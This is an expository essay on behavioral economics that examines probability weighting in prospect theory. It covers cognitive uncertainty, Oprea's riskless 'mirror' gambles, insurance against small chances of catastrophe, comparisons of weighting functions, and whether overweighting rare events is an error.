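To test the account, Enke and Graeber asked 500 people online to value gambles that paid between $15 and $25 with chances from 1 to 99%. After each answer, participants stated how certain they were that the gamble's true value to them lay within 50 cents of it. They expressed some doubt in 83% of cases, and the more doubt they expressed, the less their valuations responded to the chance of winning. The slope relating valuations to the chance of winning was about .34 lower at 50% doubt than at no doubt. When participants expressed no doubt, the median answer showed essentially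 no probability weighting.

The averages are less tidy than the medians. Even at zero doubt, the fitted line for the average answer has a slope of only .73. Some people may have made errors without noticing, or the flattening may have a further cause unrelated to doubt.

To test whether doubt causes flat responses or only accompanies them, Enke and Graeber made some problems harder. For example, they wrote a 10% chance as (7×6/2 − 11)%, or drew the chance at random from a range around the original figure. People became less certain, and their answers became flatter. Prospect theory with a fixed weighting function does not predict this, because the chance of winning was effectively the same.

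A straight line does not explain why responses are steeper near the ends. Enke and Graeber suggest that people find extreme chances easier to value, and participants expressed less doubt about a 95% chance than about a 60% chance. Impossibility and certainty would then affect decisions strongly because they are the easiest cases to understand. But the account does not explain where the default comes from, and the default determines how the total effect divides between the two ends.

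Evidence on cognitive ability is mixed. Belle and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Choi and coauthors in which people with lower cognitive scores, or under time pressure, were more sensitive to extreme probabilities relative to intermediate ones. But in Enke and Graeber's data, doubt had little relation to scores on a reasoning test.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, made a stronger case against weighting by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, so this set was worth exactly $22.50 and any other valuation was a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

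The 184 participants in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, too high when few boxes held money and too low when most did. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed more of the usual anomalies in lotteries also showed more of them in mirrors (a correlation of .62), and only 14% showed them in lotteries alone. The fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions with university students, more training and stakes five times as high, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea also reports that Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical behavior in simple choices between two options, which suggests that the result does not depend on asking people to state a value.

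Researchers disagree about the mirrors but not about the pattern in lotteries, which dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated, according to the research blog Data Colada. A re-analysis of Oprea's data, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attributes the similarity between mirrors and lotteries to the 75% of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. These participants also valued a plainly better option below a worse one 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. When asked, 75% of participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both, but we would expect that answer whether they used one shortcut for both or misunderstood the mirrors.

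This criticism is weaker against Enke and Graeber. Their gambles involved real chances, so nobody could confuse them with a riskless version, and attention checks and comprehension questions excluded 53% of the people who tried to take part. Their finding that harder problems produce flatter answers would hold even if the answers to Oprea's mirrors reflected only confusion.

Even if the mirror result is correct, it need not count against prospect theory as a description. Tversky and Kahneman traced the shape of the weighting function to diminishing sensitivity, a general feature of perception that could affect a sum of money spread over 100 boxes as easily as a chance. But the result would change how to treat the choices. Oprea argues that if the anomalies are mistakes, they reveal little about people's tastes for risk, and policy should not accommodate them. The options traders partly fit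 this view, because they valued known chances without the distortion. However, their bets on stocks they knew well were still subadditive.

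## What the principle says about small chances of catastrophe

In prospect theory, a chance p of losing x is worth w(p)v(−x), so the decision weight of a disaster determines how much someone will give up to avoid it. Tversky and Wakker analyze losses in essentially the same way as gains, so two predictions follow from lower subadditivity. Raising the chance of a disaster from zero should add at least as much weight as an equal increase in an existing risk. Removing a risk entirely should also be worth at least as much as an equal reduction that leaves some of it.

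On the curve for Tversky and Fox's data, the weight added by an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 depends heavily on the existing risk. It is .0065 when there was no risk before, .0040 when the risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and .0012 when it rises from 5% to 5.1%. Cutting a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 removes a weight of .0025, while eliminating the remaining 1 in 2,000 removes .0040.

That curve describes chances of winning money, and Tversky and Kahneman allow a separate weighting function for losses. The two functions seem similar, at least for chances of 5% and 95%. If value is proportional to money, their 1992 medians for losses imply weights of .08 and .84, compared with .09 and .85 on the curve for gains. Wakker warns that there is less evidence about losses, and cites a 2003 experiment by Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber in which sensitivity was similar for gains and losses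 but the weights were higher for losses.

### Insurance that covers half the risk

Kahneman and Tversky tested the second prediction in 1979 with a policy they called probabilistic insurance. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine being undecided about whether to insure some property at the regular premium. Probabilistic insurance cost half as much. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that the customer would pay the other half of the premium and be fully compensated, and a 50% chance that the company would refund the payment and cover none of the loss. Eighty percent of the students would not buy it.

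Under expected utility, a risk-averse person should buy it. Let the uninsured loss have a utility of 0, let having neither a loss nor a premium have a utility of 1, and let p be the chance of damage. Someone who is undecided about full insurance must give a utility of 1 − p to paying the whole premium. The new policy leads to the loss with probability p/2, to the whole premium with probability p/2, and otherwise to half the premium. It is better than full insurance if

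u(half the premium) > 1 − p/2.

Paying the whole premium lowers utility by p. For a risk-averse person, the first half of a payment lowers utility less than the second half does, so paying half the premium lowers it by less than p/2, and the inequality holds.

The weighting function reverses this result. If value is proportional to money, the owner of a $100,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down would pay up to about $650 for full insurance, but only about $250 to halve the risk, which is less than half the full premium. That $250 is still about five times the $50 reduction in expected loss.

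One hypothetical question about an odd contract is limited evidence, because people may have other reasons to dislike a policy that pays out by chance, such as suspicion of the company. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that installing a burglar alarm or replacing old tires also reduces a risk without eliminating it, and people do pay for these things. The principle predicts only that they would pay more for an equal reduction that left no risk.

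### One chance in a million

Many catastrophes are far less likely than 1 in 1,000, and for such chances the predicted weight depends heavily on the formula. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived one from assumptions about how preferences between gambles change when all their chances shrink:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Prelec plotted his weighting function with α = .65 for chances as low as one in a million. The table compares it with Tversky and Fox's curve and the straight line .07 + .76p, which is implied by the 1995 medians.

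| Chance | Tversky and Fox's curve | Prelec's curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .092 | .130 | .108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | .0065 | .030 | .071 |
| 1 in 1 million | .00006 | .004 | .070 |

The three formulas give similar weights to a 5% chance, but at one in a million the largest weight is more than 1,000 times the smallest. If value is proportional to money, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $1, would pay up to about $56, $4,000 or $70,000 to remove the risk, depending on the formula.

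The straight line is the easiest to rule out. Tversky and Wakker use it only for the middle of the scale, and it would make the weight drop from .07 to zero at impossibility, whereas they assume a function without jumps in their formal theory. Choosing between the two curves is harder. With a $100 prize, a one-in-a-million chance is worth about half a cent on Tversky and Fox's curve and 40 cents on Prelec's, amounts too small for an experiment with ordinary stakes to measure well. The principle can't be used to choose among the three formulas either, because they all satisfy the lower condition.

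The formulas also differ in how much extra value they give to reducing a risk to zero. Halving a one-in-a-million risk reduces its weight by 38% on Tversky and Fox's curve, by 16% on Prelec's and by almost nothing on the straight line. Prelec wanted to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. Someone who feels this way will see little point in a safety measure that only halves a remote risk.

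### Disasters that people ignore

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to either ignore or overweight very small chances. They suggested in 1979 that people discard some unlikely events while simplifying a problem, before they weigh the options.

In some insurance experiments, some participants ignored a small chance of loss while others in the same group bid far too much to insure against it. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money over repeated rounds for insurance against a $4 loss, with the chance of loss ranging from 1 to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected 4 cents. With a $40 loss, a similar split appeared and persisted over 50 rounds. McClelland and colleagues note that field evidence shows the same division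 between people who dismiss unlikely hazards and people who worry too much about them.

The average bids at higher chances are also hard for prospect theory to explain. At 90%, the curve predicts a bid of about $3.10, while the expected loss is $3.60. Perhaps repeated bidding taught people to use expected values, as pricing gambles for a living may have taught the options traders. If so, the repetition didn't have the same effect on bids at 1%.

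A single curve can also fit the average of a divided group without describing anyone in it. The curve gives a 1% chance a weight of .031, so insurance against a $40 loss should be worth $1.25. If half the participants bid nothing and the other half bid $2.50, the average would match this prediction.

The split persists when the stakes are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities of loss, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest would pay more. This fits the larger possibility effect that the 1995 studies found for uncertain sources.

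Some earlier results conflict with the principle even more. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), by Slovic and colleagues, reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil finds this surprising because most real insurance covers rare, large losses, and adds that later studies found a somewhat smaller effect.

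Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a large loss is not much worse than a small one. Prospect theory's value function has this property, but probably not strongly enough. A 10% chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 have the same expected loss. If value is proportional to money, the fitted curve makes insurance worth about $14 against the first risk and $65 against the second. To reverse the order, value would have to grow more slowly than the .67th power of the loss, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated the power at .88.

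The other explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against chances below some threshold, and this contradicts lower subadditivity. Someone who gives no weight to any chance below 1 in 1,000 would ignore a chance of 6 in 10,000, but adding it to another chance of 6 in 10,000 takes the total over the threshold. The added chance therefore counts more when it raises an existing risk than when it makes a disaster possible. This person might pay to halve a risk of 12 in 10,000 but would pay nothing to remove the rest. This violates lower subadditivity even with the boundary constants, because the lower condition excludes only comparisons close to certainty.

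Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, derive a threshold from expected utility. In their theory, finding out the true probability of a rare event takes money or effort, which can stop people from buying insurance even at a favorable price. If the expected loss is only a few dollars, spending an evening studying the risk may not be worthwhile. The theory may explain why homeowners go without flood insurance, but it is less useful for explaining why participants paid nothing when the experimenter had already told them the exact probability.

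A longer time frame may make people less inclined to dismiss a risk. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest encouraging people to insure by showing them the cumulative chance of a loss over many years. In their experiments, which used real incentives, the effect persisted when people decided repeatedly and learned from experience. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. If only the weighting function mattered, showing people the 26% figure would make long-term insurance less attractive, because thirty separate weights for a 1% chance add up to .94, while the single weight for a 26% chance is .27. The longer time frame probably works because people had been ignoring the small annual chance.

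### Rare events learned from experience

People usually learn about hazards from experience, without being told the odds. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, Barberis describes a 2004 study by Hertwig and colleagues in which participants learned about gambles by sampling the outcomes as often as they liked. They then chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, while people who are told the probabilities usually do the opposite.

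Part of the reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. The same thing happens with real hazards. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, 74% of households will go 30 years without one. A household that concludes that floods don't happen has underestimated the risk, and we can learn nothing about its weighting function from its failure to insure. But sampling error did not account for all of the underweighting in Hertwig and colleagues' data.

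In markets, Barberis finds many signs that people give rare events too much weight. Homeowners choose insurance with low deductibles, which limits what they would pay in the unlikely event of a claim. Few retirees buy annuities, perhaps because they focus on the small chance of dying soon after paying for one. Investors may demand high returns on shares because they give occasional crashes too much weight.

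Barberis offers two ways to reconcile these examples with the sampling experiments. People may work out many risks by simple reasoning, which makes the decision more like one with stated odds. For instance, a share that has lost most of its value looks like a lottery ticket even to someone who has never owned such a share. Alternatively, people may overweight rare events outside the laboratory even when they learn about them from experience. Investors, for example, may overweight the crashes they have lived through.

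Mistaken beliefs could also explain all these market examples. A buyer who chooses a low deductible may overweight the chance of a claim, or may think a claim is more likely than it is. A 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Barberis cites, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. If someone mistakes a 1-in-1,000 risk for a 2-in-1,000 risk and then weights it by the fitted curve, the weight rises from .0065 to .0105.

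Misjudging a disaster's probability can also reduce the weight people give it. Barberis notes that people often judge an event's probability by how easily they remember examples. Heavy news coverage makes plane crashes easy to remember, but before 2008 few people could recall conditions like those of 2005 or 2006 leading quickly to a financial crisis.

To separate belief from weighting, researchers need data on what people believe, which is hard to get outside the laboratory. Barberis cites indirect evidence from a 2011 study by Kumar, Page and Spalt, who found that investors in Catholic regions of the United States had a stronger preference for lottery-like investments than those in Protestant regions. Protestant churches are less tolerant of gambling, so people in both regions may be drawn to a small chance of a large gain, with more of them resisting it where their church disapproves.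 This favors weighting over false belief as the explanation, though the regions may differ in other ways.

### Whether extra weight is an error

Barberis calls overestimation a mistake but is less sure that overweighting is one. As Wakker points out, someone who gives a .001 chance a decision weight of .01 need not believe that the event is ten times as likely as it is. Repeating the correct figure to someone who already believes it would not change the decision.

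Some insurance choices are harder to defend because they violate basic laws of probability. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that changes in wording led consumers to make such choices in hypothetical cases. Giving extra weight to a correctly understood chance doesn't violate these laws, so any objection to it has to come from a theory of how people should choose.

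Suppose a safety agency can afford only one of two programs, in towns of the same size. The first eliminates a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for each resident. The second cuts a risk of 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Expected utility favors the second program because it prevents twice as many expected deaths. On the fitted curve, however, the first removes slightly more decision weight (.0065 against .0063), so an agency that followed the curve would choose it and let more people die on average.

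Tversky and Wakker write that the sensitivity index s could serve as an index of rationality if one accepts expected utility as the standard for rational choice. The experiments do not show that one should accept that standard.

A second objection, which does not depend on counting expected deaths, is that probability weighting can make people abandon their plans. Barberis mentions this inconsistency, and the fitted curve produces it in the following example. A storm has a 10% chance of approaching a house, and if it approaches, it has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The owner can buy emergency cover for $180, but only once the storm is approaching. Before the storm's path is known, the owner compares a 10% chance of paying $180 with a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If value is proportional to money, the first is as bad as a sure loss of $26 and the second as bad as a sure loss of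 $31, so the owner plans to buy. Once the storm approaches, the choice is between paying $180 for certain and a 10% chance of losing $1,000, which is only as bad as a sure loss of $145. The owner now refuses the cover, despite having planned to buy it in exactly this situation.

Expected utility can also justify placing extra value on eliminating a risk. Removing a danger completely, unlike halving it, lets a person stop worrying about it and checking for it. These benefits are themselves outcomes, so a person can value them without distorting any probability. They may justify some of what a homeowner pays for full insurance, but they would not explain a preference for zero risk in a laboratory gamble where the only outcomes are sums of money.
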